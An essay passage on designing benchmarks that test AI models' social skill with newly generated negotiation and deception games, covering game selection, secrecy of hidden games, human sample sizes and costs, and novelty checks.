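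Existing tests cover parts of this design. The Concordia contest changed the scenarios and the partners, but the partners were programs. The recent Overcooked experiment used human partners and new kitchens, but the agent already knew the rules. *AI GameStore* and *GVGAI-LLM* supply large collections of games, but their results come from models playing alone. No published benchmark seems to generate new games of negotiation or deception and have a model play them with strangers.

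Generating such games looks feasible. *Ludii as a Competition Platform* (2019) listed creating new games among the problems that general game playing researchers work on, and current language models can write rules in plain English. Choosing which games to use is harder. *AI GameStore* proposes drawing on every game that people could create and others could enjoy, which excludes the many possible games that nobody would want to play. A social test similarly needs to define the range of games it covers. Otherwise, a designer could unwittingly generate 50 versions of Werewolf and report the average score as a measure of general social skill.

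### What unfamiliarity costs

Hidden games are hard to keep secret. When a company's model plays one on the company's own servers, the rules and moves pass through those servers, and human players may discuss the game afterwards. Scores on public games can differ from scores on hidden ones even before anyone deliberately trains on the public games. Zeng and colleagues report that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on ARC-AGI-3's public set and 7.8% on the hidden one, although the public games may just be easier.

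A designer could use each game only once, but this takes a lot of people. In a six-player game, a model that plays 100 matches, each with five strangers who have never seen the game, would need 500 people. If the model wins about half its matches, the margin of error is still about ten percentage points either way. A baseline of 100 matches between people would take 600 more. The same people could return for each of ten different games, but with ten matches per game, the margin for any single game would be about 31 points. Even Epoch's single-player baseline could have cost up to $27,000 before bonuses, at $30 an hour for up to 60 hours per player.

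New games may also resemble old ones. If a game is just Werewolf with the werewolves renamed smugglers and the village renamed a port, a model can reuse every tactic it has read about. One check is to give some players a strategy guide for the closest known game. If the guide raises their scores a lot, the new game is probably too similar. If it doesn't help, that is weaker evidence that the game is different, since the model may already know what the guide contains.

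A test game shouldn't be completely new. People use experience from old situations in new ones, and a game so strange that nothing they know about other people applies would hardly test social competence. The rules only have to differ enough that no ready-made strategy works.

People and models also start with very different experience. A person has spent decades among other people, while a model has been trained on more conversations than anyone could hear in a lifetime. This makes it hard to compare how efficiently they learn, since the tens of hours counted for the person don't include childhood. The difference matters less when testing whether a player is socially competent now, provided the experience isn't specific to the game.

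A high score would be hard to interpret too, because people play worst in their first match. A model that learns the rules immediately may win while the other players are still working out when to vote, and the ARC-AGI-3 results suggest that the best current models would have this advantage. A designer can reduce it by keeping the rules short and having everyone practise with scripted players until they pass a quiz. But the practice has to stop early, or the players will start the test with strategies already worked out.
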